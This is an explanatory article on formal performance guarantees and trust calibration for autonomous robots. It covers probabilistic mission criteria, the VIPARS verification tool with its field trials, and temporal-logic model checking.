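# Formal performance guarantees and trust calibration for autonomous robots

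## What a robot guarantee says and what trust means

A performance guarantee for an autonomous robot is a statement that the robot will meet given criteria, either always or with at least a given probability, as long as certain conditions hold. Engineers derive such guarantees from mathematical models, trials, or both. Trust calibration concerns whoever has to act on them, and means matching one party's trust in another to the other's reliability in the situation at hand. Research on trust in machines began with aircraft and industrial plants. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored one long line of work on mission guarantees because a robot searching for a weapon of mass destruction may get only one attempt.

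Suppose a wheeled robot enters a basement room to look for a suspected biohazard. It must stop within 1 metre of the object, and it has 100 seconds to do so. These two limits are the mission's criteria. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, write success in missions of this sort as

Success = (r ≤ R_max) and (t ≤ T_max),

where r is the robot's final distance from its goal and t is the time it took. The commander must then decide how often success is often enough. If she settles on four times in five, the guarantee she wants is

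P(r ≤ 1 m and t ≤ 100 s) ≥ 0.8.

The 0.8 is the probability threshold. It reflects what a failure would cost and what else she could send.

A program cannot satisfy this inequality by itself, because whether the robot reaches the object also depends on how its wheels grip, how well its camera sees and where the object lies. Deriving the guarantee therefore requires an environment model, a mathematical description of the robot's body, sensors and surroundings, including any uncertainty about them. For the basement robot, the model might include a bell curve for the gap between commanded and actual speed, another for heading, a floor plan, and an even spread of possible positions for the biohazard. Many efforts to check robot software leave out such a model. Lyons and colleagues give the example of a bomb-disposal robot. Analysis of the program alone might establish that the robot has cut the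 power wire, but it cannot establish that the bomb has not exploded, because the state of the bomb lies outside the program.

No model covers everything, and whatever a model fixes in advance becomes an assumption that must hold in the room for the derived figure to apply there. For example, a model may assume that the floor has the same grip as when engineers calibrated the wheels, that the door is open, and that nobody moves the object. A figure such as "eighty per cent" is incomplete without its assumptions.

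### Always, with a probability, with a confidence

Lyons, Jiang and colleagues, in *Characterizing Performance Guarantees for Multiagent, Real-Time Systems*, build up to the probabilistic form from a simple mission in which a robot drives repeatedly from A to B. If the motors, sensors, terrain and program are all free of uncertainty, the robot either always completes n trips in time t or never does, so the guarantee is a yes or a no. If the terrain has patches that slow the robot, and the patches differ between runs, some runs meet the deadline and others miss it. The designer can keep the yes-or-no form by asking whether the expected time for n trips is within t, but an average can hide frequent failures. A basement robot that stops 0.2 metres from the biohazard in half its runs and 1.4 metres away in the other half has an average stopping distance of 0.8 metres, which is comfortably inside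 the limit, yet it fails half its missions.

So the designer asks instead what share of a very large number of runs would meet the criteria. That figure also leaves out how bad the failures are. Lyons and colleagues compare two robots that are both likely to end up near B, but when they miss, the first misses narrowly and the second usually ends up far away. A commander might accept a robot that stops 1.1 metres from B one time in five but refuse one that gets stuck behind a cabinet equally often.

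A probability of success over very many runs is also hard to interpret for a mission that happens once. The guarantee gives the commander a useful reason to prefer this robot to her other options, but a single success or failure is little evidence of whether a probability of 0.8 was correct.

A designer can still make an "always" guarantee in an uncertain world by assuming limits on the uncertainty. For example, if wheel slip never exceeds 5 per cent and range error never exceeds 10 centimetres, it may be possible to prove that the robot always stays clear of the walls. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of formal guarantees for systems that combine software and physical machinery, notes that this kind of guarantee doesn't specify how likely the limits are to hold, so "always" can sound stronger than it is. A probabilistic guarantee such as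 Pr(collision) ≤ ε gives an upper limit on the remaining risk.

When engineers don't know a robot's success rate, they can estimate it from trials and state how confident they are in the estimate. Suppose the basement robot succeeds in all fourteen of its trials. A robot with a true success rate of 0.8 would do this only about 4 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044), and a worse robot would do it less often, so the engineers may state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 0.8. The 80 per cent describes how often the robot succeeds, while the 95 per cent means that engineers who applied this method to many robots would set the bound too high for at most one in twenty. High success rates take many trials to establish, and a claim of 0.99 at the same confidence requires 299 straight successes. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and take place under the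 conditions of the mission.

Criteria differ in what they cover as well as in how strong they are. A safety criterion requires that nothing bad happens, and a performance criterion requires that the task gets done. Lyons and colleagues use the older computer-science word "liveness" for the latter, which includes whether the robot arrives at B and whether it arrives n times before time t. Their safety examples include avoiding every obstacle on the way and reading the radiation sensor at least ten times a second. The two kinds of criteria are in tension. A robot that never leaves the doorway will never hit anything in the basement, but it is useless. Somewhat confusingly, guarantees of both kinds are called "performance guarantees", so a commander who hears that a robot comes with one still has to ask what it covers, since a proof that the robot never touches a wall doesn't show that it will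 ever find the biohazard.

### From the model to the real robot

Verification uses analysis to determine whether the program, together with the environment model, meets the criteria. Validation runs the real robot, or a simulation of it, and compares the outcomes with the predictions. In *Getting it right the first time*, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues regard physical trials as crucial because their systems are probabilistic. Their analysis yields a "probability landscape", a surface of success rates over different time limits and distances, and it takes repeated runs to find out whether the robot's actual success rates match it.

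In their 2017 work, the analysis agreed with the robot trials in one mission and disagreed in another. In the first, two robots leapfrogged through an indoor course past one to three obstacles whose positions varied. The team ran 100 trials and compared them with the analysis only after finishing both. At the edge of the region where the analysis predicted certain success, the robots succeeded about 99 per cent of the time. In the other mission, a single robot followed a series of waypoints. With a time limit of 415 seconds, the analysis gave a success probability of 0.18, but the robot succeeded in 76 per cent of trials. That limit fell in the narrow band where the predicted probability rises from zero to one, so a small error in predicted travel time could change the predicted probability greatly. Lyons and colleagues advise designers to keep their criteria out of that band.

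Li and colleagues state in one line what has to be true for a result about a model to carry over to a machine:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G), where u = (w, e, m, x).

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". On the basement mission the letters stand for the following.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the basement |
|---|---|---|
| w | The real system | This robot, with its worn tyres |
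| e | The conditions during operation | The floor, the light and the clutter on the day |
| m | The model | Equations for motion, noise curves, floor plan |
| x | Material from the design stage | Calibration logs, images used to train the detector |
| Ĝ | The guarantee about the model | In the model, success has probability of at least 0.8 |
| A | The assumption | The floor, light and object match the model and the logs |
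| G | The guarantee about the real robot | In this basement, success has probability of at least 0.8 |

In words, if the model has the property and the assumption holds between the model and the world, then the real robot has the property. The assumption ranges over all four of w, e, m and x because it is a claim about how they fit together. Li and colleagues give the example of "no distribution shift", which means that what the robot observes on the mission follows the same statistical pattern as the data engineers used to train and calibrate it. Whether that condition holds depends on both the data and the basement. Li and colleagues also require that it be possible for an assumption to be false. When they collected 423 assumptions from published papers, they excluded claims such as the environment "behaves reasonably", because no observation could count against them.

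Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee, but their formula makes it one part of a sufficient condition. A false assumption therefore does not imply that the robot will perform worse than guaranteed. If the basement floor turns out to be wet, the robot may still succeed four times in five, but the commander loses her reason for expecting it to. Similarly, the analysis would have supported no guarantee above 0.18 for the 415-second mission, yet the robot did far better.

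### Trust, reliance and deference

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Both conditions hold when the commander sends the robot in, because an outcome that matters to her depends on what it does, and she cannot be certain of the result.

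Lee and See chose "attitude" because earlier writers had used "trust" for an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, and the act of making oneself vulnerable. They adopt a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is then an attitude, and reliance, the act of letting another party do or decide something, is a behaviour. An observer can see whether the commander sends the robot, but it is harder to tell whether she trusts it, and she can easily do one without the other. She may trust the robot but leave it in the truck because there is no time to set it up, or doubt that it will succeed but send it anyway because the alternative is to send people.

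A robot that has to reason about trust needs a definition of trust it can compute. In *Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) narrow Lee and See's definition to one party's belief that another will act in a way that reduces the first party's risk, where the first party has put its own outcomes at risk. The party that takes the risk is the trustor, and the party whose action the outcome depends on is the trustee. Their running example is the trust fall, in which one person leans back and a partner either catches them or does not. From the definition, they derive formal conditions that a robot can use to recognize such situations.

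A program can store a belief as a probability and revise it. On Lee and See's account, an attitude also involves feeling. Wagner and Arkin consider replacing "attitude" with "belief" inconsequential, and for their purpose it probably is. But two operators who both put the robot's success rate at 0.8 may trust it to different degrees, and the narrower definition can't represent that difference.

The narrower definition does not require the trustor to be human. Wagner and Arkin observe that work on automation has mostly dealt with how far people decide to trust machines, whereas they want a robot to recognise when its own choice demands trust. In the basement, the camera might pick up an ambiguous red shape, and the operator, watching the video, might tell the robot that this is the biohazard. If the robot drives over to it, it uses much of its 100 seconds acting on her judgement, and the success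 of the mission depends on her being right. If it would otherwise have searched elsewhere, it is deferring to her by letting her decision replace its own, and this deference is reliance with the robot as trustor.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it corresponds to what the trustee can do. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and undertrust (their word is "distrust") falls short of it. Overtrust can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, relied on a malfunctioning navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Trust also needs what Lee and See call resolution, so that a large change in capability produces a comparable change in trust, and specificity, so that it attaches to the right function.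 The basement robot steers almost perfectly but often misses objects in dim light, so an operator who trusts it "about 80 per cent" for every function will watch its steering too closely and its object detection too little.

In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Lewis, Sycara and Walker consider trust in robots harder to understand than trust in older automation, because an autonomous robot can respond to situations its designers neither programmed nor foresaw. Good behaviour in familiar rooms is therefore a weaker guide to what the robot may do next.

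### A guarantee as a ground for trust

A guarantee can supply the figure that calibrated trust is supposed to match. People also base their trust on experience, reputation and what they know of how a machine works, and a guarantee's usefulness depends on how they interpret it. In *An Analysis of Displays for Probabilistic Robotic Mission Verification Results*, O'Brien and Arkin showed verification results to 41 people and asked them either to run a robot mission or to hand the job to a human team. When the results gave a 70 per cent chance of success, 29 people ran the mission. At 30 per cent, 23 still did. Neither choice was wrong, because the scenarios also described risks to the human team, and those risks differed. Still, only six fewer people ran the mission when the forecast was 40 percentage points lower, which suggests that the number alone had little influence on their decisions.

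Even a forecast of 100 per cent holds only within the model's assumptions. O'Brien and Arkin describe success in that region as guaranteed "ignoring unmodeled possibilities". A commander who reads "100 per cent" without knowing that the model assumes an open door will overtrust the robot in front of a closed one. Another, who reads "18 per cent" without knowing how unreliable the analysis is in the steep part of its curve, may leave behind a robot that succeeds three times in four. Lewis and colleagues report that faults do not necessarily reduce the trust of people who knew about them beforehand, so telling operators about such limits need not put them off. A robot that relies on a person also needs to know the conditions in which that person is reliable. If an operator has correctly identified a hundred objects in well-lit images, the robot has good reason to defer to her in good light,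 but hardly any in a room full of smoke.

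## Checking a mission program against a model of its environment

Before she sends a robot into the basement, the commander wants to know how likely it is to meet her two limits. A team from Fordham University and the Georgia Institute of Technology built software to answer such questions without running the robot. *Designing Autonomous Robot Missions with Performance Guarantees* (Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, 2012) describes the software as part of a three-year effort for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The team was still publishing results in 2017.

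The software takes the robot's program, a model of the robot and its sensors, a model of the room, and the commander's criteria. It returns a probability of success and curves showing how that probability changes if the commander allows more time or a larger miss distance. It turns the program and the models into a set of equations, then uses them to calculate how the distribution of the robot's possible positions changes.

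### From a drawing to a set of processes

In MissionLab, a graphical toolkit for programming robots, the designer draws the mission as a finite state automaton, a diagram of circles and arrows. Each circle is a behaviour, such as driving to a point while steering around obstacles. Each arrow is labelled with a trigger, the sensor condition that makes the robot switch to the next behaviour. *Performance Verification for Behavior-based Robot Missions* (Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, 2015) describes a search for a biohazard that needs only three behaviours. The robot wanders until its camera detects the colour of the container, drives towards it, and stops when it is near.

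Programs like this are "behaviour-based". They contain rules for responding to what the sensors report, which helps in a room nobody has mapped.

For the check, software translates the drawing into PARS (Process Algebra for Robot Schemas). A process algebra is a notation for programs made of processes that run one after another or side by side and pass messages to each other. Other groups had often rewritten robot software by hand in a formal language before verifying it. Lyons and colleagues object that the rewritten version may differ from what the robot runs, and point out that even published descriptions of well-known algorithms have contained errors. O'Brien, Arkin and colleagues, in *Automatic verification of autonomous robot missions*, describe an automatic translator from the drawing to PARS, so the designer never has to learn PARS.

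PARS joins processes in three ways. "P ; Q" runs Q after P, "P | Q" runs both at once and waits for both to end, and "P # Q" runs both at once and ends as soon as either does. In outline, the basement mission becomes

Sys = Mission | Robot | Sensors | Room.

Mission is the translated program, and Robot, Sensors and Room model its environment. The four processes communicate through ports. Mission sends velocity commands to Robot, Robot passes its new position to Sensors, and Sensors combines this with the layout from Room to model the camera and laser readings that Mission receives. When the real robot runs the mission, the same ports connect Mission to real motors and a real camera.

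Lyons and colleagues intended designers to pick a robot, its sensors and a type of building from a library rather than write the environment model themselves. As of their 2015 work, however, the team had built only the models that its own experiments needed, so anyone with a different robot or kind of floor would have had to start by measuring it.

### One repeating cycle

VIPARS (Verification in PARS) is the part of the software that does the checking. Its first difficulty is that parallel processes can take their steps in many different orders. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and something might go wrong in one that is left unchecked.

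VIPARS avoids this by requiring every process to be a loop. A process that needs a message from another has to wait for it, which rules out most of the orders. An algorithm called SysGen matches each message sent with the message received until every loop has completed a whole number of rounds, a stretch called the system period. Similarly, the combined timetable of two bus lines, one running every 10 minutes and the other every 15, repeats every 30 minutes. Once SysGen has found the system period, the parallel network reduces to a single loop, and analysing one round of it is enough.

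The next step is to extract equations from that round. Consider a robot driving down a corridor towards a goal at position g. In each round, Mission reads the robot's position r, with some sensor error e₂, and commands a speed proportional to the distance left. The motors add an error e₁, and the robot moves at the resulting speed for a time Δt. From two processes of this kind, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, in *Verifying Performance for Autonomous Robot Missions with Uncertainty*, derive the equation

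r′ = r + [s(g − (r + e₂)) + e₁]Δt,

where r′ is the new position and s sets how strongly the controller responds to distance. Suppose the goal is at 10 metres, the robot is at 4 metres, s is 0.1 per second and Δt is one second. If the sensor reads 0.2 metres too far and the motors run 0.02 metres per second slow, the robot ends the round at 4 + 0.1 × 5.8 − 0.02 = 4.56 metres.

The team calls such an equation a flow function. VIPARS builds it by tracing every message back to the process that sent it, until the equation contains only the system's own variables and its errors. It applies the flow function n times to follow the mission for n rounds.

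VIPARS doesn't need a list of the system's states. Model checking, the more common approach, works through the states a system can reach, and their number is the product of the number of values each variable can take. If the basement room is 10 metres square and an engineer divides it into 10-centimetre cells, with 36 headings and 10 speeds, one robot has 3.6 million states and two robots have about 13 trillion. In VIPARS, a second robot adds a second set of equations, and the work of extracting them grows in proportion to the number of processes. Lyons and colleagues compare VIPARS with a system by Kiekbusch and colleagues, which also translated behaviour-based programs automatically but then used a model checker. Because of the number of states, that system could check whether an obstacle-avoidance behaviour switched on, but not how the robot then moved.

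### Pushing probabilities forward

So far the flow function describes a single run with one particular set of errors. VIPARS has to cover all possible runs, so it replaces each uncertain number with a probability distribution. The flow function then gives the probability of each position one round later, given the robot's current position. Linking the rounds produces a dynamic Bayesian network, a chain in which the distribution of each variable depends on the variables one step earlier. VIPARS starts with a distribution for the robot's initial position and calculates the new distribution after each step, along with the probability that the criteria are met. It stops when that probability passes the commander's threshold or the time limit runs out.

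Suppose a robot takes 20 one-metre steps along a straight line, and the error in each step is independent of the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. The variances add, so the total variance is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05 square metres, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.22 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, the robot has about a 97 per cent chance of finishing within 0.5 metres of the 20-metre mark and about a 63 per cent chance of finishing within 0.2 metres.

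These figures count only errors along the direction of travel. If the robot also drifts sideways by a similar amount, the chances fall to about 92 and 33 per cent. The assumption that errors are independent from step to step makes a bigger difference. If the error comes from an incorrect wheel size, for example, it is the same at every step, and the standard deviation after 20 steps is 1 metre. The chance of finishing within 0.5 metres is then 38 per cent.

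Assuming independence also causes errors in the flow function. VIPARS adds uncertain quantities by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum when the quantities are independent. The quantities in the corridor equation aren't independent, because the robot's speed depends on its position. A robot that has fallen behind gets a higher speed and partly catches up. With s at 0.1 per second, this should narrow the spread of positions by a tenth in each one-second round, before new errors widen it again. Convolution instead widens it slightly. Lyons and colleagues use convolutions throughout the probabilistic version of their equation, so taken literally it overstates the uncertainty for this kind of controller. The problem is smaller for the missions in their 2017 work, where the robot heads for each waypoint at a fixed speed until it gets close.

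Propagating distributions in this way is fast. *Establishing A-Priori Performance Guarantees for Robot Missions that include Localization Software* (Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that many of its checks took no more than a few minutes, even with extensive logging. A designer can therefore change the program and check it again several times in an afternoon.

### When the robot may have hit something

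A single bell curve can describe the likely position of a robot in open space, but not once the robot might have collided with something. Lyons and colleagues describe a robot that drives past a sharp corner without using its sensors. In some runs it drifts into the corner and gets stuck, and in the others it reaches the goal.

Suppose four runs in five reach the goal and the fifth ends at a corner 5 metres short of it. The average final position is 1 metre short of the goal, and the standard deviation is 2 metres. A bell curve with those values gives the robot about a 17 per cent chance of finishing within half a metre of the goal, when the real figure is close to 80 per cent. The curve also peaks 1 metre short of the goal, where the robot never stops.

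VIPARS therefore represents each uncertain quantity as a mixture of Gaussians, a set of bell curves with weights that add up to one. For the corner, one curve is at the goal with a weight of 0.8 and another is at the corner with a weight of 0.2. VIPARS creates the second curve when part of the position distribution runs into the wall. It cuts the distribution at the wall and replaces each piece with a bell curve that has the same mean and spread, and a weight equal to the piece's share of the total. In a doorway, this produces a small cluster on each side of the frame for the runs that hit it, and a larger cluster that continues down the corridor.

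In their 2017 work, Lyons and colleagues also use mixtures to represent obstacles. Eight small round bell curves can approximate a rectangular crate, and sixteen give a sharper outline. The designer marks where an obstacle might be. VIPARS then works out whether the robot would sense it by measuring how far the robot's bell curves overlap with the obstacle's. It uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical curves and approaches 0 as they move apart. Two round curves with standard deviations of 0.25 metres and centres 1 metre apart score about 0.14. The coefficient measures similarity between distributions, which isn't quite the same as the chance that the robot and the obstacle come within sensor range, so the weights that depend on it are approximate.

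When the model includes obstacles, ignoring the dependence between position and velocity causes serious errors. For example, a robot may have drifted left, where it senses a rubbish bin and swerves away, or right, where its path is clear. The position mixture then has two curves, "left" and "right", and the velocity mixture also has two, "swerve" and "straight on". An ordinary sum pairs every position with every velocity, so it gives weight to two impossible cases, a robot on the left that drives straight into the bin it has sensed and a robot on the right that swerves although its path is clear. The resulting errors carry forward into every later step.

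Lyons and colleagues fix this by giving each bell curve a colour. A sensor reading takes the colour of the position that produced it, and so does any velocity that results from the reading. When VIPARS adds two mixtures, it combines only curves of the same colour. With two possible positions and two possible obstacles, there are four sensor readings, two of each colour. Combining these with one goal-seeking velocity for each position gives four results. Without colours it would give eight, half of them impossible. The colours keep the hypotheses about the robot separate, although within each bell curve VIPARS still treats position and velocity as independent.

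### Comparing predictions with robots

Lyons and colleagues tested the corner example by putting a box in the path of a Pioneer 3-AT, a four-wheeled research robot, and running it 40 times. VIPARS had predicted that the robot's probability of reaching its goal would be below the required 80 per cent. The team found no significant difference between the predicted and observed success rates.

In their 2015 work, Lyons and colleagues tested two longer missions. In one, the robot drove up a ramp, through a loading dock and along a 40-metre hallway to a room in the basement. It navigated by dead reckoning, estimating its position from its own movements alone. VIPARS predicted a 72 per cent chance of success, and the robot succeeded in 28 of 40 runs, or 70 per cent. In the other, the robot had 60 seconds to find a biohazard container in a room of about 10 by 12 metres. VIPARS predicted an 85 per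 cent chance of success, and the robot succeeded in 88 of 106 runs, or 83 per cent.

The first of these matches is weaker evidence than it looks. Forty runs are too few to distinguish 72 per cent from 60 or 80. The model for that mission also contained no walls, yet most of the failures happened when the robot got stuck at a corner near the third waypoint. VIPARS did give that waypoint the lowest chance of success, at 81 per cent, so it pointed the designer to the right part of the route. But it based that estimate on accumulated position error, and whether that error causes a failure depends on how much room the corner leaves. A wider hallway could have led to far fewer failures without changing the prediction. The search mission is better evidence because its model included the walls and its trials covered container positions spread evenly around the room.

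The two robots that leapfrogged past obstacles in the 2017 trials used "bounding overwatch", an infantry tactic in which one unit advances while another keeps watch. In Lyons and colleagues' version, the first robot drives to a lookout position and sends the message "Cleared". The second then drives past it to the next position, and they alternate until one of them is near the biohazard, represented by a red bucket. The obstacles were green rubbish bins on a tiled laboratory floor. The team counted a trial as a success only if both robots finished close enough to their goals and within the time limit.

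VIPARS divides the predicted curve for a mission like this into three regions. The predicted probability of success is zero in the "High Confidence (Unsuccessful)" region, because the criteria are stricter than the robots can meet, and one in the "High Confidence (Successful)" region. Everything between is "Uncertain". For the two robots, the unsuccessful region covered limits of up to 0.5 metres on the final distance from the goal, and the successful region began at about 2 metres. A limit of 1 metre, as in the basement, would have fallen in the "Uncertain" region.

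The observed rate of 0.99 at the edge of the successful region is close to the predicted 1.0, although one failure in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate as low as 0.95. The predicted 1.0 cannot be exact, because part of a bell curve always lies outside the limit. For a robot that gets only one attempt at a weapon, it would be useful to know whether "1.0" means one failure in a hundred or one in a million, but these trials cannot distinguish between them.

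The curves also help identify what limits the mission. With a distance limit of 1.2 metres, the predicted chance of success rose with the time allowed and then levelled off at 0.52. More time would not have helped, because by then the robots had arrived, and the remaining failures came from stopping too far from their goals. To improve on 0.52, the designer would have to choose a more accurate robot or relax the distance limit.

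### Missions with existing localization software

Dead reckoning becomes less accurate with distance, so most robots correct their position estimates by comparing laser scans with a map. The usual software for this was not written for verification. It also handles only one run at a time, estimating a particular robot's position from its scans, whereas VIPARS has to predict what would happen over all possible runs.

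Lyons and colleagues tried two ways of including it. The simpler one leaves out the laser and the map and assumes that the position estimate improves steadily:

estimated position = (1 − k) × true position + k × dead-reckoned position.

The factor k starts at 1, so the robot begins with dead reckoning alone. It then shrinks by 1 per cent at every step, a rate the team chose after running the real software on short missions. About half of the dead-reckoning error remains after 69 steps. The model is quick and easy to adjust for different software, but it assumes that localization always improves, so it cannot represent a robot that loses its place in a featureless corridor.

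The other way uses the real program, a widely used package for Monte Carlo localization. VIPARS sends a position to a simulator, the simulator moves a virtual robot there, and the localization software returns its estimate. The full method would repeat this for many positions drawn from each bell curve and build a new curve from the estimates. Lyons and colleagues instead sent only the centre of the curve and added a fixed spread around the result. They explain that the software's estimate depends on everything the robot has done so far, so the full method would have to replay the whole journey for every sample. The simplified version therefore tests the real code only on the most likely run and assumes that the other runs scatter around it by a constant amount.

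To test both models, the team sent a robot along two waypoint routes, 50 times each. One group did the analysis and the other ran the robot, and they compared results only at the end. The model with the real software agreed better with the trials in both distance and time. The simpler model was good enough where the predicted probability was high.

The team also analysed the routes with dead reckoning alone to find out whether localization was worth including. On the second route, VIPARS predicted that the robot would collide with something every time, but it predicted success when the team moved the final waypoints by 15 centimetres. With this change, the designer could drop the localization software and run a simpler program. The result is also a reason for some caution, because a map error of the same size could make the real robot collide, and the team ran no physical trials of the dead-reckoning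 version to check.

### Why the middle of the curve is unreliable

The 415-second mission used the first of these routes. VIPARS predicted that it would succeed 18 per cent of the time, but the robot succeeded 76 per cent of the time. If completion times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, for example, VIPARS would only have to overestimate the average time by about 8 seconds, or 2 per cent of the mission, to predict 18 per cent instead of 76.

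Lyons and colleagues suggest that the time predictions were wrong because VIPARS measures time only by counting rounds of the network, whereas it calculates positions with flow functions that carry uncertainty forward from step to step. The distance predictions for the same route support this explanation, since they were accurate even in the uncertain region. Lyons and colleagues propose treating time as an uncertain quantity with its own flow function.

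O'Brien and Arkin distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in the middle region. A mission with a 60 per cent chance of success may succeed or fail even if that figure is correct, and small simplifications in the model may also make it wrong. Lyons and colleagues advise the designer to keep her criteria out of this region. To do so, she can change the robot's speed limits, choose a different robot or different sensors, and rerun the check until the mission falls in the successful region. She can do all of this before anyone runs a trial, because the regions depend only on the predicted curve.

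This advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the guarantee the commander asked for, because a threshold of 0.8 falls in the middle region. If she follows the advice, she can use VIPARS to separate missions that should nearly always work from those that never will, but the exact probabilities in between lose most of their value. The 2015 missions suggest that this may be too cautious, since predictions of 72 and 85 per cent were both within about two points of the observed rates. The steepness of the curve at the chosen time limit is probably what matters. In the search mission, success depended largely on where the container was, so a few extra seconds would have changed the odds only a little. On a fixed route, nearly every run takes about the same time, so a few seconds can decide whether most of them pass or fail. A designer could tell these cases apart by looking at the slope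 of the curve as well as its height.

### What the model leaves out

Every prediction depends on measurements of a particular robot. For the 2017 trials, the team ran one robot repeatedly on one kind of floor, at a set speed and over a range of distances and angles. From these runs they fitted separate error distributions for driving, turning and what they call "skitter".

The mixtures bring back some of the growth that VIPARS was meant to avoid. Every step combines the bell curves of one quantity with those of another, so the number of curves rises exponentially. Lyons and colleagues keep only the ten with the largest weights, and they name this pruning as a possible cause of the remaining disagreements with the trials. Pruning is a particular problem for safety criteria because it removes the least likely outcomes, such as an unusual collision. VIPARS then rescales the remaining weights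 to add up to one, which leaves the collision out of the prediction entirely. Keeping more curves would reduce the problem but slow down the check.

The overwatch model also assumed that every "Cleared" message arrived instantly and intact. In a real basement, concrete walls may block the radio, and a robot that never receives the message will wait at its lookout until time runs out. Lyons and colleagues consider delays and lost messages straightforward to add to the model. Physical contact between robots is harder to add. In the current model, each robot can sense the other as an obstacle, but they can't push each other or carry something together.

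PARS can express any program, but the efficient analysis also relies on the loops and triggers of behaviour-based software. Lyons and colleagues expect other behaviour-based toolkits to translate fairly easily and are less hopeful about other styles of robot programming. A controller that learned its behaviour from data has no drawn automaton to translate. VIPARS could in principle call it as a sealed unit, as it does with the localization software, but this would raise the same difficulty of drawing conclusions about all possible runs from a limited number of samples.

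### Later work

Part of the team examined how people read the results. In O'Brien and Arkin's study, three of the five scenarios had a clear right answer, because the predicted chance of success was either 0 or 100 per cent. In those scenarios, participants who saw only the full curves chose wrongly in 5 of 27 decisions, compared with 3 of 96 for those who also saw a summary (a number, a bar or a symbol). The summaries saved no time, because most people studied the curves anyway. O'Brien and Arkin concluded that the curves should be the main display, with a summary beside them as a check. In 2017, Lyons and colleagues listed the presentation of results and missions that include a human operator as directions for further work.

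The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) lists MissionLab and PARS among the process-algebra methods and notes that such methods seldom represent probability. PARS does represent it, which allows VIPARS to answer a question like the commander's.

Some more recent tools also check a mission program before it runs, but in a different way. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) starts from behaviour trees, branching diagrams that determine which action a robot takes next and serve much the same purpose as MissionLab's automata. The tool translates a tree for an existing model checker, nuXmv, and can also generate Python code that runs on a robot. The designer writes her requirements in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. The model checker then determines whether the tree, as modelled,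 satisfies them. This gives a yes-or-no result, whereas VIPARS estimates how often the robot will succeed.

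## Model checking and automatic construction of robot plans

An engineer gives a model checker, such as the one behind BehaVerify, a finite model of the robot and its surroundings and a requirement written in temporal logic. The checker searches every possible run of the model for one that breaks the requirement. If the search ends without finding a violation, the engineer has a proof that the model meets the requirement. Otherwise, she gets a counterexample, a step-by-step record of a run that breaks it.

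The usual model is a transition system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, one or more starting states, and labels for the basic facts true in each state. For the basement mission, a state might record where the robot is, whether the operator has cleared it to enter the room, and whether it has hit anything. A run is a sequence of states, and a requirement specifies which runs are acceptable.

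### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the robot must never hit anything, must find the biohazard at some point, and must stay out of the room until the operator clears it to enter. In symbols, this is

G ¬collision ∧ F found ∧ (¬inside U cleared).

G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". The formula "a U b", read "a until b", requires that b becomes true at some step and that a is true at every step before it. The formula is therefore false if the operator never gives clearance, even though the robot did nothing wrong by waiting outside. An engineer who doesn't want to count this as a failure has to add the assumption that the operator eventually answers.

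The operator F ("eventually") sets no deadline, so a robot that finds the biohazard after a week satisfies F found. Signal temporal logic, described in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), lets an engineer attach a time interval to F, such as 0 to 100 seconds. It can also measure the margin by which a run meets a requirement. For example, a robot that stops 0.7 metres from the object meets a 1-metre limit with 0.3 metres to spare.

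A formula can easily mean something other than what its author intended. Tumova and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must avoid an epoxy floor, a condition they print as ¬G epoxy. That formula only rules out a robot that is on the epoxy at every step, so a robot that drives across it each morning would satisfy it. The correct formula is G ¬epoxy.

### Searching every run

To check G ¬collision, the software starts from the initial states and lists every state the robot can reach in one step, then every state it can reach from those, until it finds no new ones. If it finds a collision state, the path to that state is the counterexample. If it finds none, the proof is complete, because the model has no other reachable states.

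To check F found, the software has to search for loops. A finite model can run forever only by revisiting states, so if the robot can run forever without finding the biohazard, it can do so by repeating a loop. For longer formulas, the software builds an automaton, a small machine that reads a run step by step and accepts only runs that violate the requirement. The software then searches for a run that the robot can produce and the automaton accepts.

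Model checking can find failures that a few tests would miss. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) models five robots that cross each other's paths on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. When all five had the same speed and waiting time, the checker found a collision after exploring 6,816 states. In simulations with the same settings, the robots collided in only two runs out of five, so a single test would probably have missed the problem. With varied speeds and waiting times, the checker explored all 19,264 reachable states in about half a second and found no collision.

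### Two routes to the same room

The commander asked for a probability of success, so she needs to know more than whether a collision is possible. A Markov decision process extends the transition system to include probabilities. In each state the robot chooses an action, which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the first algorithms for checking probabilistic programs to the 1980s. Mature tools such as PRISM and Storm now do the calculations.

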